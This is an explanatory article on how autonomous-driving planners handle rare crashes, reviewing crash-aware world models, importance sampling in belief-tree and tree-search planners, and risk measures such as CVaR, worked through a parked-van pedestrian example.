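Departures from the path and gaps that stopped closing accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes. In one recording, a van crosses in front of the car and the two collide. In Vista's video the van vanishes, while in GEM's the car stops. An error like GEM's is especially harmful in planning, because a planner that simulates driving on gets a video of the car braking and scores driving on as if it were as safe as braking.

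The test may overstate the neutral model's ability to interpret the traffic. The models received the car's path as four points spread over slightly more than three seconds. When the prediction started half a second before impact, all four points lay after the impact, so the path itself could contain signs of a crash, such as an abrupt end. The researchers smoothed the paths, which would weaken these signs but might not remove them. A model trained on thousands of accident videos could learn to recognise them, whereas Vista and GEM had little opportunity to. This objection applies less to the later tests of action selection, because none of their paths came from a recorded crash.

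### How the neutral world model learns from accidents

The neutral model starts from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. The researchers trained it on about 7,700 clips of routine driving from nuScenes and 7,900 clips from MM-AU, most of which show crashes. They included five copies of each clip with a turn, because straight driving would otherwise have dominated. Crashes made up 41 percent of the resulting samples.

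They also changed the training loss. An ordinary loss counts errors equally across the whole image, so a model can do well by getting the road and the buildings right, even if it gets a small, distant pedestrian wrong. The new loss multiplies the error in each part of the image by

weight = 1 + (extra weight where another road user is).

The background keeps a weight of 1, so the model still has to learn routine scenes. In a separate test, the researchers specified how another road user should move and checked whether the generated video matched. The new loss improved the match, particularly for pedestrians. The researchers did not test the loss and the accident footage separately on the 100 accident scenes, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the 86 percent.

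The routine clips from MM-AU are a useful check because they look like the accident videos. A model that had only learned to associate dashcam footage with crashes would have produced false collisions in far more than 8 percent of them. But 8 percent is only four clips out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 percent. Even a 3 percent rate could cause a lot of needless braking, because real crashes are so rare.

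### Why the share of generated crashes is not a probability

Crashes are vastly more common in the training data than on the road, which affects what the model's output means. Suppose the neutral model shows a crash in half of its videos of a certain path, and that this share reflects the training mix, in which the odds of a crash were 41 to 59. If crashes follow only 1 in 100,000 comparable moments on the road, the corrected odds are

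1 × (1/99,999) ÷ (41/59) ≈ 0.000014,

or about 1 in 70,000. In the parked-van example, slowing down is worthwhile only above 1 in 4,750, so a planner that took the 50 percent literally would make the wrong choice. The same kind of correction is necessary after risk weighting in a particle filter.

The researchers call their model "neutral" because they want it to predict safe and dangerous outcomes without favouring either. The model is much better at telling imminent crashes from routine driving, but the results do not establish that it is neutral, because nobody has shown that it produces crashes at the right rate in the many situations between these extremes.

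The planner in the study does not estimate a probability at all. It generates one video for each path and scores the video as follows:

score = safety × (5 × time margin + 5 × progress + 2 × comfort) / 12.

Each term lies between 0 and 1. Safety is 1 unless another road user comes within half a metre of the ego vehicle in the video. If that happens after *t* seconds, safety is *t*/8, so a near-contact after 2 seconds limits the whole score to 0.25. The score depends heavily on whether the hazard appears in that one video. Even a perfect world model would show someone stepping out from behind the parked van in only 1 of every 1,000 videos, and the planner would ignore the hazard in the other 999.

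### Choosing between two paths

The researchers tested this planner on NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded driving. They selected 200 scenes in which two driving systems had proposed different paths, one scoring above 0.9 out of 1 and the other below 0.2. The planner averaged 0.637 when it chose between the paths using Vista's videos and 0.783 when it used the neutral model's. An oracle that always picked the better path scored 0.959.

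Choosing a path at random would score between about 0.48 and 0.58 on these scenes. The averages imply that the neutral model led to the better path in roughly four out of five scenes, and Vista in roughly three out of five. This is a real improvement, but on an unusual set of scenes. A better world model helps much less when two proposed paths are about equally good.

In February and March 2026, the researchers also drove an electric van towards a pedestrian dummy that someone pulled across the road on a cart. They ran six trials, and in three of them the dummy came from behind a parked vehicle. From each trial they chose five frames from before the dummy began to cross and five from while the driver was responding to it. At each frame, the planner had to choose between driving on and braking, and the driver's action counted as correct.

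| World model | Correct before the crossing | Correct during the response |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 30 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Neutral world model | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The neutral model's three errors were all decisions to brake at the last frame before the dummy moved. In one frame from a crossing, its video of driving on scored 0.06 and its video of braking scored 0.98. Vista's videos scored 0.75 for driving on and 0.59 for braking, so the planner chose to drive on towards the dummy.

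These 60 decisions are much weaker evidence than 60 separate encounters, because frames from the same trial show nearly the same scene. The van approached at 2 to 4 m/s. Under the EU regulation's braking assumptions, a car at 4 m/s can stop in a little over 2 metres, so it can safely wait until a pedestrian appears before braking, which a car at 50 km/h often cannot do. The trials also counted braking before the dummy moved as a mistake, even when the dummy was still behind the parked vehicle. They therefore tested whether the model recognised a crossing that had started, not whether it allowed for a hidden pedestrian.

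A human drove the van throughout, and the model could not have replaced the driver. The model takes about 23 seconds to generate a four-second video, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 320 metres in those 23 seconds. It also uses a single front camera, so it cannot anticipate a conflict that develops to the side.

### Synthetic failures

*AD-R1* (Yan, Tang et al., 2025) had described much the same fault, under the name "optimistic bias", in predictions of unsafe actions by the ego vehicle. When an ordinary world model was given a path that led towards a pedestrian or onto a lawn, the pedestrian might disappear or the grass might turn into asphalt. Accident footage only partly addresses this, because a planner needs to evaluate many bad paths that nobody has driven.

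Yan and colleagues therefore make failures out of safe recordings:

1. Take a recording from nuScenes and choose a target, which can be a point just off the road, a solid object, or the predicted position of another road user.
2. Bend the ego vehicle's path gradually towards the target.
3. Recalculate the recorded scene as it would look from the new path.
4. Mix these failures into the training data, so that they make up 20 percent of the samples.

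The "impartial" world model predicts a three-dimensional occupancy grid for the next 3 seconds instead of a video. An additional training term penalises any distance between the ego vehicle's predicted position and its position on the specified path. This term targets the most common fault of Vista and GEM, in which the ego vehicle avoids the collision by leaving its path.

The synthetic crashes are easy to make and cover cases that cameras rarely record. However, other road users move exactly as they did in the original recording, so a pedestrian does not jump back and a car does not spin after being hit. This matters little if the system only needs to recognise that two objects overlap, but it prevents the model from learning how people react to a vehicle that is driving badly.

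Yan and colleagues use the world model in training instead of on the road. A driving policy, the software that turns sensor data into a path, proposes several paths. The world model predicts the outcome of each, and training makes the policy more likely to choose paths that score above their average. They tested several versions on NAVSIM, with scores given here on a scale of 0 to 100.

| How the driving policy learned | NAVSIM score |
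|---|---|
| Imitation of recorded driving only | 88.1 |
| Refined with an ordinary world model | 85.3 |
| Refined with a world model trained on synthetic failures | 89.1 |
| With changes that keep predictions on the specified path | 89.3 |
| With more detailed rewards as well | 89.8 |

The drop to 85.3 is the most important result because it shows that training with an optimistic world model can be worse than using no world model. The gains are less impressive as evidence about crashes, since the collision component of the score rose only from 98.2 with the original policy to 98.5 with the final one. The scores for staying on the road and making progress rose more, from 96.2 to 97.5 and from 82.2 to 84.8. Yan and colleagues also report that their model predicts failures much better than earlier ones, but the same synthetic process produced both the 450 test clips and the failures used to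 train the model.

### A separate estimate of collision probability

A planner can also ask for the probability of a collision directly. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, add a small network, called a risk head, to a world model. For each proposed sequence of actions, the risk head estimates the probability that a collision will have happened by each point in the next 1.6 seconds. The planner then calculates

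score = predicted reward − 50 × average collision probability.

The training data come mostly from CARLA, a driving simulator, where failures do no harm. Thirteen partly trained driving programs made their own mistakes, and scripts made a competent one brake late or hesitate. The simulation continued after each mistake so that its consequences could unfold, which produced about 30,000 collisions. At every step, an expert driving program recorded what it would have done, so the data include corrections as well as mistakes.

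Drivers brake hard mostly when they are in danger, so a network trained on driving data may learn that braking makes a collision more likely. Qu and colleagues counter this by penalizing the risk head whenever it predicts a higher risk for the same actions with harder braking. The penalty assumes that braking harder does not raise the risk, but in another simulator, where the traffic replays recordings and cannot react, slowing down can cause a rear-end collision, and they switched the penalty off for part of the training.

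The risk head's output is also not a true probability. Because collisions are rare even in this data, the training counts each collision example 20 times as heavily as an example without one. If the true probability is *p*, a network that fits this training perfectly will output

20*p* / (1 + 19*p*).

A true risk of 1 percent therefore becomes about 17 percent, and an output of 50 percent corresponds to a true risk of about 5 percent. Engineers can reverse this distortion with the same formula, but the result would still reflect the collision rate in the training data, which is far higher than on the road.

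On 76 simulated routes, each driven three times, adding the risk term reduced collisions with pedestrians from 20.6 to 12.7 per 100 km. The share of routes completed without a collision rose from 38 to 50 percent, and the share of drives on which the vehicle became blocked fell from 7.0 to 4.8 percent. A later version, trained on additional encounters with pedestrians, had 5.5 pedestrian collisions per 100 km, but it became blocked on 11.0 percent of drives, up from 6.6 percent for the version just before it.

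The risk head predicted collisions far more reliably in its training data, where the final system was not driving, than when the final system drove. It gave a probability above 50 percent during the last second before impact in at least 95 percent of the training collisions. It gave no false alarms in 4,500 decisions, although these came from only 150 stretches of driving. When the final system drove, it had 68 collisions while moving. In the 1.6 seconds before impact, the predicted probability rose above 50 percent in only 4 percent of its collisions with vehicles and 5 percent of those with pedestrians.

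This is partly a selection effect. The planner avoids actions that the risk head rates as dangerous, so most of the remaining collisions are ones the risk head failed to predict. Qu and colleagues also prove that a planner tends to overestimate the value of the action it chooses, even if the model's errors average to zero for every action. Suppose two paths are both worth 10, and the model's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 8 or 12. The planner picks the higher estimate, which is 12 in three cases out of four and 8 in the other. The chosen estimate therefore averages 11, although the path is worth only 10. With hundreds of proposed paths, there are many more chances to overestimate the value of a dangerous one.

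A separate risk head may not be necessary. DreamerV3, a method that learns by practising inside a world model, was trained on the same simulated data without one. On the same routes, it had 1.1 pedestrian collisions per 100 km, compared with 5.5 for SAFER, and about the same overall driving score. However, in the other simulator's safety-critical tests, DreamerV3 crashed in 44 percent of scenarios and SAFER in 31 percent. Access to recorded failures may therefore matter more than how a system represents risk, though the effect of the risk term within SAFER suggests that both can help.

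SAFER is also fast enough to use while driving. It evaluates 270 possible futures in about 22 milliseconds because it predicts a compact summary of the scene instead of generating images. But it receives an exact overhead view from the simulator, so these results don't show how it would perform when real sensors miss a hazard.

### Questions about what would have happened

Developers often say world models can answer counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened in a recorded drive if the car had braked earlier. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that the usual method answers a different question, because it gives the model the start of the recording and a new path but not the rest of the recording.

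Suppose a car emerges from a side street partway through a recording, and an investigator asks what would have happened if the ego vehicle had accelerated. The opening frames do not show that the car is about to emerge. A model that sees only those frames may generate a perfectly reasonable future in which the side street stays empty, but that is not what would have happened on this occasion. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, the usual method samples from

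*p*(video | history, new action),

while the counterfactual also depends on what the recording later showed:

*p*(video under the new action | history, recorded continuation).

To measure the difference, they ran 186 cases in CARLA, where they could replay the same scene with a different action. They scored each generated video by whether it looked more like the true replay, which scores 1, or a replay in which the event never happened, which scores 0. Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld, another world model, scored 0.31, so videos from both models were closer to the replay without the event.

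They then estimated the distance to each point in the recorded images, redrew those points from the ego vehicle's new position, and had the world model fill in the gaps. The scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. In a simpler version of the method, using images from half a second earlier removed nearly all the improvement, which suggests that the gain came from information about the event and not just from sharper images.

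The method covers only the first second after the change of action and assumes that other road users don't react to the ego vehicle. Over a longer period, as Zhang and colleagues point out, a pedestrian who would have stopped might instead keep walking. The synthetic crashes in AD-R1 have the same strength and weakness, because they preserve what the other road users did in the recording.

This is a serious problem for crash investigations but less of an objection to using world models for planning. During planning, there is no recording of what happens next, and a video that shows an empty side street is not wrong if the street will probably stay empty. But the planner also needs the future in which a car emerges and a reasonable estimate of its probability, and a single video per path cannot provide both.

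## Sampling rare outcomes with limited computing time

A planner can simulate many futures per action instead of one, but a vehicle that replans several times a second may have time for only a few dozen. In the parked-van example, a set of 20 randomly drawn futures has only a 2 percent chance of including one in which the person steps out. The planner would need about 3,000 futures to have a 95 percent chance of including this event at least once.

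A sample that includes the step-out only once still gives a poor estimate. If one of 20 futures contains the step-out, the estimated cost of keeping speed is 500 instead of 10. In the 98 percent of cases where none does, the estimate is zero. If such a planner drew 20 new futures ten times a second, the car would slow down briefly about once every five seconds and otherwise keep its speed.

*Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) gives a general rule for the size of this error. If an event has a small probability *p* and the planner draws *m* samples, the standard error is about 1/√(*mp*) times the true value. For the van, the standard error is about 71, or seven times the true cost of 10. Reducing it to 10 percent of the true cost would take about 100,000 samples.

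### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws futures from an altered distribution in which the rare event is common, and then corrects for the change. If *p*(x) is the true probability of a future x, and *q*(x) is the probability of drawing it, then

expected cost = Σ cost(x) × *p*(x) = Σ [cost(x) × *p*(x)/*q*(x)] × *q*(x).

The two sums are equal because *q*(x) cancels. The second is the average of the bracketed quantity over futures drawn from *q*, so the planner can multiply each simulated cost by the weight *p*/*q* and average the results.

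Suppose a step-out has a probability of 0.001, but the planner draws it half the time. A future with a step-out then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and a future without one has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998.

| Action | Weighted cost if someone steps out | Weighted cost if nobody does | Average | Standard error, 20 samples | Standard error, ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 20 | 0 | 10 | 2.2 | 71 |
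| Slow down | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| Crawl | 0.12 | 119.88 | 60 | 13.4 | 0 |

The averages are the true expected costs. With 20 samples, the planner now slows down on 99.9 percent of passes, up from 2 percent. Ordinary sampling would need about 20,000 samples to estimate the cost of keeping speed with the same precision.

The estimate for crawling gets worse, even though crawling always costs 60. Normalised importance sampling fixes this by dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of samples, which gives exactly 60 every time. It biases other estimates, but the bias shrinks as the number of samples grows.

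### How a poor sampling distribution makes matters worse

For a single plan whose costs are never negative, the best sampling distribution draws each future in proportion to its probability times its cost. For keeping speed, it draws only futures in which someone steps out. Each sample then contributes exactly 10, and the estimate has no error. But with the same samples, the estimated cost would be 0.5 for slowing and 0.06 for crawling, so the car would crawl past every van. The samples leave out the passes on which nobody steps out and crawling wastes 60 units. A planner that compares several actions therefore needs ordinary futures as well as dangerous ones.

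Engineers can also boost the wrong version of a hazard. Suppose half of all step-outs happen at the front of the van and half at the rear, but the engineers think only of the front. They draw front step-outs half the time and rear ones once in 100,000 samples. Almost every set of 20 samples will then contain no rear step-outs, and the estimated cost of keeping speed will be about 5, half the true figure. The samples will also agree closely, suggesting a standard error of about 1. The real standard error is about 350, five times worse than with ordinary sampling, because each rear step-out, though rare, adds 25,000 to the estimate.

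Janson and colleagues reduce this risk by combining several sampling distributions, one for each point where the robot's path passes close to an obstacle. Each distribution shifts the simulated motion errors so that the robot tends to drift into that obstacle. The planner adjusts the path until the collision probability is close to a chosen limit. This took roughly 5 to 10 seconds and a few thousand simulated runs in total. Accurate estimates can also prevent needless caution. In one layout, two common approximations put the collision probability above 20 percent when the true value was 1 percent.

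### Belief trees and DESPOT

The van example treats the decision as a single choice, but a real car keeps sensing and can change its plan. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the system cannot see the full state of the world and chooses actions according to its belief. The planner looks ahead with a belief tree, which starts from the current belief and branches on each possible action and then on each observation the sensors might make. Each new node holds the updated belief. The planner works back from the end of the tree, choosing the best action at each node and averaging over the possible observations.

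These trees grow very quickly. With 3 actions, 10 possible observations and 5 steps, the last level has 24.3 million nodes. Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, describe a smaller tree built from sampled scenarios:

1. Draw a fixed number of scenarios, such as 500. Each consists of a starting state drawn from the belief and a list of random numbers that settles every later chance event.
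2. Simulate every sequence of actions under every scenario, adding only the observations that occur.
3. Search the tree for the plan with the highest average reward, minus a penalty for each decision point in the plan.
4. Take the first action, update the belief with the new observation, and start again.

With 500 scenarios, the last level of the example has at most 121,500 nodes. The penalty in step 3 discourages elaborate plans that suit only the sampled scenarios. Ye and colleagues prove that if a simple plan is nearly optimal, relatively few scenarios are enough to find a good plan. In practice, 500 worked well on some very large problems. But a set of 500 ordinary scenarios has only a 39 percent chance of including the person behind the van at all.

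### Importance sampling in a belief tree

Luo, Bai and colleagues, in *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, add importance sampling to this method and call the result IS-DESPOT. It can alter the distribution of starting states, movements and observations. The estimated value of a plan becomes the average over scenarios of

Σ *w*(t) × γ^t × reward(t),

where γ is a discount factor that reduces the value of later rewards, and *w*(t) is the product of the ratios *p*/*q* for every chance event up to time t. The search uses these weighted rewards at each node. Otherwise it works as before.

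Because the ratios multiply, a change that works well for one event can work very badly when repeated. Suppose a step-out has a probability of 1 in 1,000 at each of ten steps, and the planner raises it to one half every time. Ordinary driving, with no step-out, will then make up only about 1 in 1,000 sampled scenarios, and each of those will have a weight of about 1,000.

The same problem affects the guarantee that, with high probability, the chosen plan is worth at least a set fraction of the best plan's value, minus an error that mostly shrinks as the number of scenarios grows. This error is proportional to the largest possible reward and the largest possible weight. Any altered distribution makes some futures less likely than they really are, so the largest weight is always above 1. The guarantee is therefore weaker than for ordinary DESPOT, and the support for importance sampling comes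 from the experiments.

Luo and colleagues learn the sampling distribution from 50,000 offline simulations per task. They record which states the planner passes through and the total reward that follows, then group the states by a few hand-chosen features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The new distribution is

*q*(state) ∝ *p*(state) × √(mean² + variance),

using the mean and variance of the later reward in each group. In one test, a tiger is behind the right-hand door 1 percent of the time and behind the left-hand door otherwise. Opening the right-hand door when the tiger is there costs 10,000. The square root is about 5 for the common state and 756 for the rare one, so the planner draws the rare state 60 percent of the time.

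Unlike this formula, the risk function in Thrun and colleagues' particle filter measures how much the system loses by not knowing its state. This formula would give many samples to a state in which every action is equally disastrous, although that state cannot affect which action the system chooses.

### Results of IS-DESPOT

The table gives average rewards, where higher is better. Each planner had one second per step.

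| Task | DESPOT | IS-DESPOT | IS-DESPOT, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger behind one of two doors | −2.20 | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Aircraft avoiding a moving obstacle | −1.05 | −0.87 | −0.44 |
| Robot searching for landmines | −11.09 | −3.45 | −3.69 |
| Rover collecting rock samples | 18.37 | 18.30 | 18.68 |
| Pocman, a version of Pac-Man with hidden ghosts | 317.90 | 315.13 | 326.92 |

Importance sampling helped most in the tiger and landmine tasks. In the tiger task, it gave nearly optimal results with 32 weighted scenarios, which ordinary DESPOT did not match with 500. In the landmine task, it led the robot to set off fewer mines. In the aircraft task, only the normalised version showed a clear gain, since the other version's confidence interval overlaps with that of ordinary DESPOT. Importance sampling made little difference in the rock task, which has no rare disasters.

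The choice of distribution mattered in Pocman. Raising the chance that a ghost would chase the player by the same amount at every distance gave a score of 317.02, no better than ordinary DESPOT. The learned distribution raised the chance by amounts that varied with distance and, with normalised weights, scored highest in the table.

The method also ran on a one-seat vehicle in a university plaza at up to 1.2 m/s, replanning its speed three times a second from 100 scenarios. The researchers chose the sampling distribution by hand because they had too little driving data to learn one. They made three kinds of event more likely to be sampled: a pedestrian suddenly changing direction, a pedestrian walking into the vehicle, and the brakes failing to respond for several steps. In a staged encounter, a pedestrian walked towards one building and then turned towards another. With ordinary DESPOT,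 the vehicle accelerated and needed an emergency stop, whereas with IS-DESPOT it held its speed and slowed in time.

In simulation, importance sampling reduced the collision rate to nearly a quarter, while journey times and acceleration stayed similar. However, the rates were below 1 in 1,000 over 15,000 drives, so each comparison involves at most about 15 collisions.

### Real-time planners for traffic

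Choosing the sampling distribution by hand becomes harder in dense traffic. *LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) trains a neural network to choose it for each situation. The network learns to pick the intentions of nearby road users that leave the planner with the lowest value, while the planner looks for the best response. The weights still correct the estimates, so sampling an intention more often does not make it count as more probable.

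The planner *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) runs much faster and searches 64 scenarios in parallel on an ordinary processor. It plans eight seconds ahead, choosing among nine manoeuvres that each last two seconds. After choosing a sequence of manoeuvres, it draws another set of scenarios to refine the exact path. Here it uses importance sampling to sample dangerous intentions more often, but only for road users whose predicted paths cross the vehicle's.

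Without this restriction, the planner might rarely sample normal traffic. If 20 road users each had a 1 percent chance of doing something unusual, and the planner raised each chance to 50 percent, only about one scenario in a million would show everyone behaving normally.

Vec-QMDP plans in 14 milliseconds, or 65 including predicting how other road users will move. On the hard scenes of nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, it scored 82.8 out of 100 when the other vehicles replayed their recorded paths. Its predecessor, *Hi-Drive* (2024), which also used importance sampling to refine paths, scored 81.2 and took 503 milliseconds. These times come from a server processor, and Jin and colleagues estimate that a vehicle's computer would be about 2.2 times slower.

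The paper says that its fast search revealed rare dangers such as aggressive cut-ins, but it does not test the planner without importance sampling, so how much importance sampling contributed is unknown. The first stage may also miss the hazard, because it draws its 64 scenarios from the ordinary belief, and a 1-in-1,000 event then appears in only 6 percent of searches. The later stage only refines the sequence of manoeuvres already chosen.

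The planner saves computing time by assuming that all uncertainty disappears after the first manoeuvre. When it plans to pass a van, for example, it treats whether anyone will step out as settled two seconds into the pass. If someone is still hidden at that point, this assumption makes keeping speed look safer than it is.

### Tree search with rare catastrophes

Monte Carlo tree search grows its tree one simulation at a time and has to decide which action to try next. A common rule, called UCB1, picks the action with the highest value of

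average reward so far + *c* × √(ln *n* / *n*ᵢ),

where *n* is the total number of tries and *n*ᵢ is the number for that action. The second term favours actions that the planner has seldom tried. The right value of *c* depends on the range of possible rewards, and a catastrophe makes that range much larger.

Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, illustrate the problem with two actions that usually cost about 30 and 70. When both also had a 10 percent chance of costing 1,000, a *c* of 50 led to the better action only 60 percent of the time. A *c* of 400 worked better there but wasted many tries when there was no catastrophe. They propose three remedies:

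- Adaptive UCB keeps both a small and a large *c* and learns from the results which one suits each part of the tree.
- A second method models ordinary and catastrophic rewards separately, along with the probability of each. It makes a random guess from what it has learned so far and picks the action that looks best under that guess.
- Splitting copies a simulation when it gets close to a catastrophe and runs each copy onward separately. The planner averages the copies' results, so the extra simulations do not make the catastrophe count as more likely.

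In one test, a drone that had lost its GPS signal had to avoid four others. Adaptive UCB scored 24 percent above the average of the six methods tested, and the second method scored 28 percent above it. Splitting a simulation when two drones came within 500 feet, and again within 200 feet, raised adaptive UCB's score by another 16 percent and changed computing time by less than 10 percent. The scores combine progress and safety, so they do not show how many collisions each method prevented.

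Of the three methods, only splitting produces more samples of the catastrophe, and it needs warning stages like those distances. It would help less with the parked van, where the person may be hidden until they step out. The other two methods make better use of the catastrophes that the planner happens to sample. In the two-action tests, the catastrophes had probabilities of up to 10 percent.

The same limitation applies to newer tree searches that focus on the worst outcomes. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) stores the whole distribution of results for each action instead of the average. It proves that the method's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* after *n* simulations, so halving the error takes four times as many simulations. With 20 simulations, the stored distribution will still usually contain no step-out. *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under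 PAC-Level Guarantees* (2025) addresses the shortage of samples by also considering distributions that differ from the sampled one by up to a set amount.

### Training the predictor to output dangerous futures

Another approach is to train the motion predictor to output dangerous futures more often than they happen, as in *RAP* (Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues, 2022). A simple planner can then average the costs of a few predictions without weighting them.

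They start with a trained predictor that turns random numbers into possible paths. A second network learns to shift those random numbers, given the road user's past movement, the ego vehicle's plan and a chosen level of caution. Its training has two aims:

1. The average cost of the shifted predictions should match the average cost of the worst outcomes among many ordinary predictions. A caution level of 0.95 refers to the worst 5 percent.
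2. The shifted distribution should stay as close as possible to the original.

In a simulated road crossing, pedestrians walked 25 percent more slowly than in training. The values below measure how close the car came to a collision, and lower is better.

| Predictor and planner | 64 predictions | 1 prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary predictor, planner that focuses on the worst outcomes | 0.37 | 0.46 |
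| RAP, planner that takes a plain average | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The advantage with a single prediction is large, but the pedestrians were equally likely to walk slowly or quickly, so the dangerous behaviour was not rare. For the parked van, a caution level of 0.95 would raise the step-out from 0.1 to 2 percent of predictions, and a set of 20 predictions would still miss it two-thirds of the time. Nishimura and colleagues warn that their method may be inadequate for extremely improbable catastrophes.

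A higher caution level would make step-outs appear in more predictions, but it would also change the decision. At 0.998, half the predictions would contain a step-out. Without weights, the estimated costs would be 5,000 for keeping speed, 252 for slowing and 60 for crawling, so the car would crawl. In this example, it would crawl at any caution level above about 0.991. Importance sampling that also sampled step-outs half the time would give the true costs of 10, 2.5 and 60.

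The shifted predictions are therefore useful for comparing plans but misleading as forecasts. On Waymo's data, the average final error of the closest of 16 predictions rose from 3.8 to 10.1 metres at a caution level of 0.95. Any other part of the system that relies on forecasts of what a road user will probably do should use the original predictor.

### Mixing ordinary and dangerous predictions

Zhao and Soatto (2025) point out in *Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* that importance sampling ensures rare behaviour appears in the samples but does not correct a model that underestimates how often that behaviour happens. If the model gives the step-out a probability of 1 in 100,000, importance sampling will estimate the cost of keeping speed at 0.1, and the car will keep its speed.

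For each candidate plan, their method generates two ordinary predictions and eight in which the nearest road user moves towards the car, then averages the costs of all ten. They tested it on a pedestrian who either runs into the road or walks into it slowly. The car has to slow down for the runner but should pass ahead of the slow walker, because slowing down would make the car and the walker reach the same spot at the same time. Scores are out of 100.

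| What the planner uses | Fast runner | Slow walker |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ordinary predictions | 59.2 | 100.0 |
| Worst ordinary prediction | 91.9 | 49.0 |
| Average over the mixture | 74.2 | 100.0 |

Using only predictions biased toward danger gave an overall score of 62.1, lower than the 79.6 from ordinary predictions alone and the 87.1 from a mixture of the two.

The 80 percent share of dangerous predictions is a setting, not an estimate of probability. Every test scene contained a jaywalker or a driver running a red light, so the scores do not measure how the method would behave around the far larger number of people who stay on the pavement.

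*Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) presents a sampling planner that allows for errors in its model's probabilities, and reports far fewer catastrophic failures on two benchmarks when the model was wrong. It plans for the worst probabilities within a chosen range. If the range for the step-out ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the car would slow down, and if it extended above 11.6 percent, the car would crawl.

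## Weighing rare harm against the cost of caution

A planner that has sampled both ordinary and dangerous futures has a range of possible costs for each action. To choose an action, it needs a risk measure, a rule that turns each range into a single number. Different rules can make the car keep its speed, slow down or crawl past the parked van, even with the same probabilities.

### Four risk measures and the parked van

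| Risk measure | Keep speed | Slow down | Crawl | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 2.5 | 60 | Slow down |
| 99 percent quantile | 0 | 2 | 60 | Keep speed |
| Mean of the worst 1 percent | 1,000 | 52 | 60 | Slow down |
| Worst case | 10,000 | 502 | 60 | Crawl |

Expected cost weights each outcome by its probability. Planning for the worst case ignores probability, so a car would drive very slowly even if someone stepped out only once in a billion passes. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) remark in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* that a car whose goal was never to crash would never leave the garage.

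The 99 percent quantile, or value at risk, is the smallest cost that an action exceeds on no more than 1 percent of passes. A person steps out on only 0.1 percent of passes, so the quantile for keeping speed is 0. It would still be 0 if the penalty were a billion instead of 10,000.

The mean of the worst 1 percent is known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). In 100,000 passes, the worst 1,000 consist of the 100 in which someone steps out and 900 uneventful ones. If the car slows, these cost (100 × 502 + 900 × 2)/1,000 = 52 on average. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, give the general definition:

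CVaR(X) = minimum over *z* of { *z* + E[max(X − *z*, 0)] / α },

where X is the cost, E is the average over all outcomes and α is the fraction of worst cases, here 0.01. For slowing, the minimum is at *z* = 2, which gives 2 + (0.001 × 500)/0.01 = 52.

CVaR in effect inflates the probability of the hazard. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which trains a driving planner with CVaR, shows that the measure multiplies the weight of a rare worst outcome by 1/α until the outcome's probability reaches α. When α is 1 percent, a pedestrian with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is weighted as if the probability were 1 in 10. Slowing becomes worthwhile above a probability of 1 in 475,000, and crawling above 1 in 862. The pedestrian in the example is just below the threshold for crawling, so the car would crawl if the designers set α to 0.5 percent.

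Akella and colleagues also describe the entropic value at risk, which is never lower than CVaR at the same level. At the 1 percent level, it is about 376 for slowing and 60 for crawling, so the car would crawl.

### Limits on collision probability

Many planners set a limit on the probability of a collision and choose the best plan that stays within it. This chance constraint is equivalent to a limit on a quantile. If a loss may exceed a threshold on at most 1 percent of passes, its 99th percentile can't be above that threshold.

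A chance constraint therefore also ignores the severity of a collision. Suppose slowing makes an impact with the pedestrian milder but doesn't prevent it. The collision probability is then 0.1 percent whether the car slows or keeps its speed. Any limit above 0.1 percent allows both options, so the car keeps its speed to avoid the delay, while any lower limit rules out both and forces the car to crawl. No limit makes the car choose slowing, although that option has the lowest expected cost.

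Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example. One plan has a cost of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 percent. Another has a cost of 1, 1.99 or ten billion, with the same probabilities. The 70 percent quantile is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so a planner that minimizes this quantile chooses the second plan despite its 20 percent chance of a cost of ten billion.

They accept chance constraints for yes-or-no events such as collisions. This seems too generous for cars, because a collision at 50 km/h is far more harmful than one at 10 km/h. Separate limits for minor and serious collisions would help, and outsiders could still check them easily.

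### Majumdar and Pavone's axioms

To decide which risk measures are sensible, Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that demands a deposit before a robot may operate. The deposit must cover the harm the robot might do, and the risk measure sets its size. They assume that all costs are in money and propose six axioms that a sensible risk measure should satisfy.

| Axiom | Requirement |
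|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If one plan costs at least as much as another whatever happens, its risk is at least as high |
| Translation invariance | Adding a fixed cost raises the risk by exactly that amount |
| Positive homogeneity | Doubling every cost doubles the risk |
| Subadditivity | The risk of two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks |
| Comonotone additivity | If two costs always rise and fall together, their risks add up exactly |
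| Law invariance | Two plans with the same probabilities of the same costs have the same risk |

The expected cost, CVaR and the worst case satisfy all six, but the quantile fails subadditivity. For example, if two independent hazards each have a 0.8 percent chance of causing a loss of 1,000, the 99 percent quantile of each is 0. The chance that at least one occurs is about 1.6 percent, so the quantile for both together is 1,000. Hazards that each look negligible can therefore exceed the limit together, as with the driver, passenger and child near the van.

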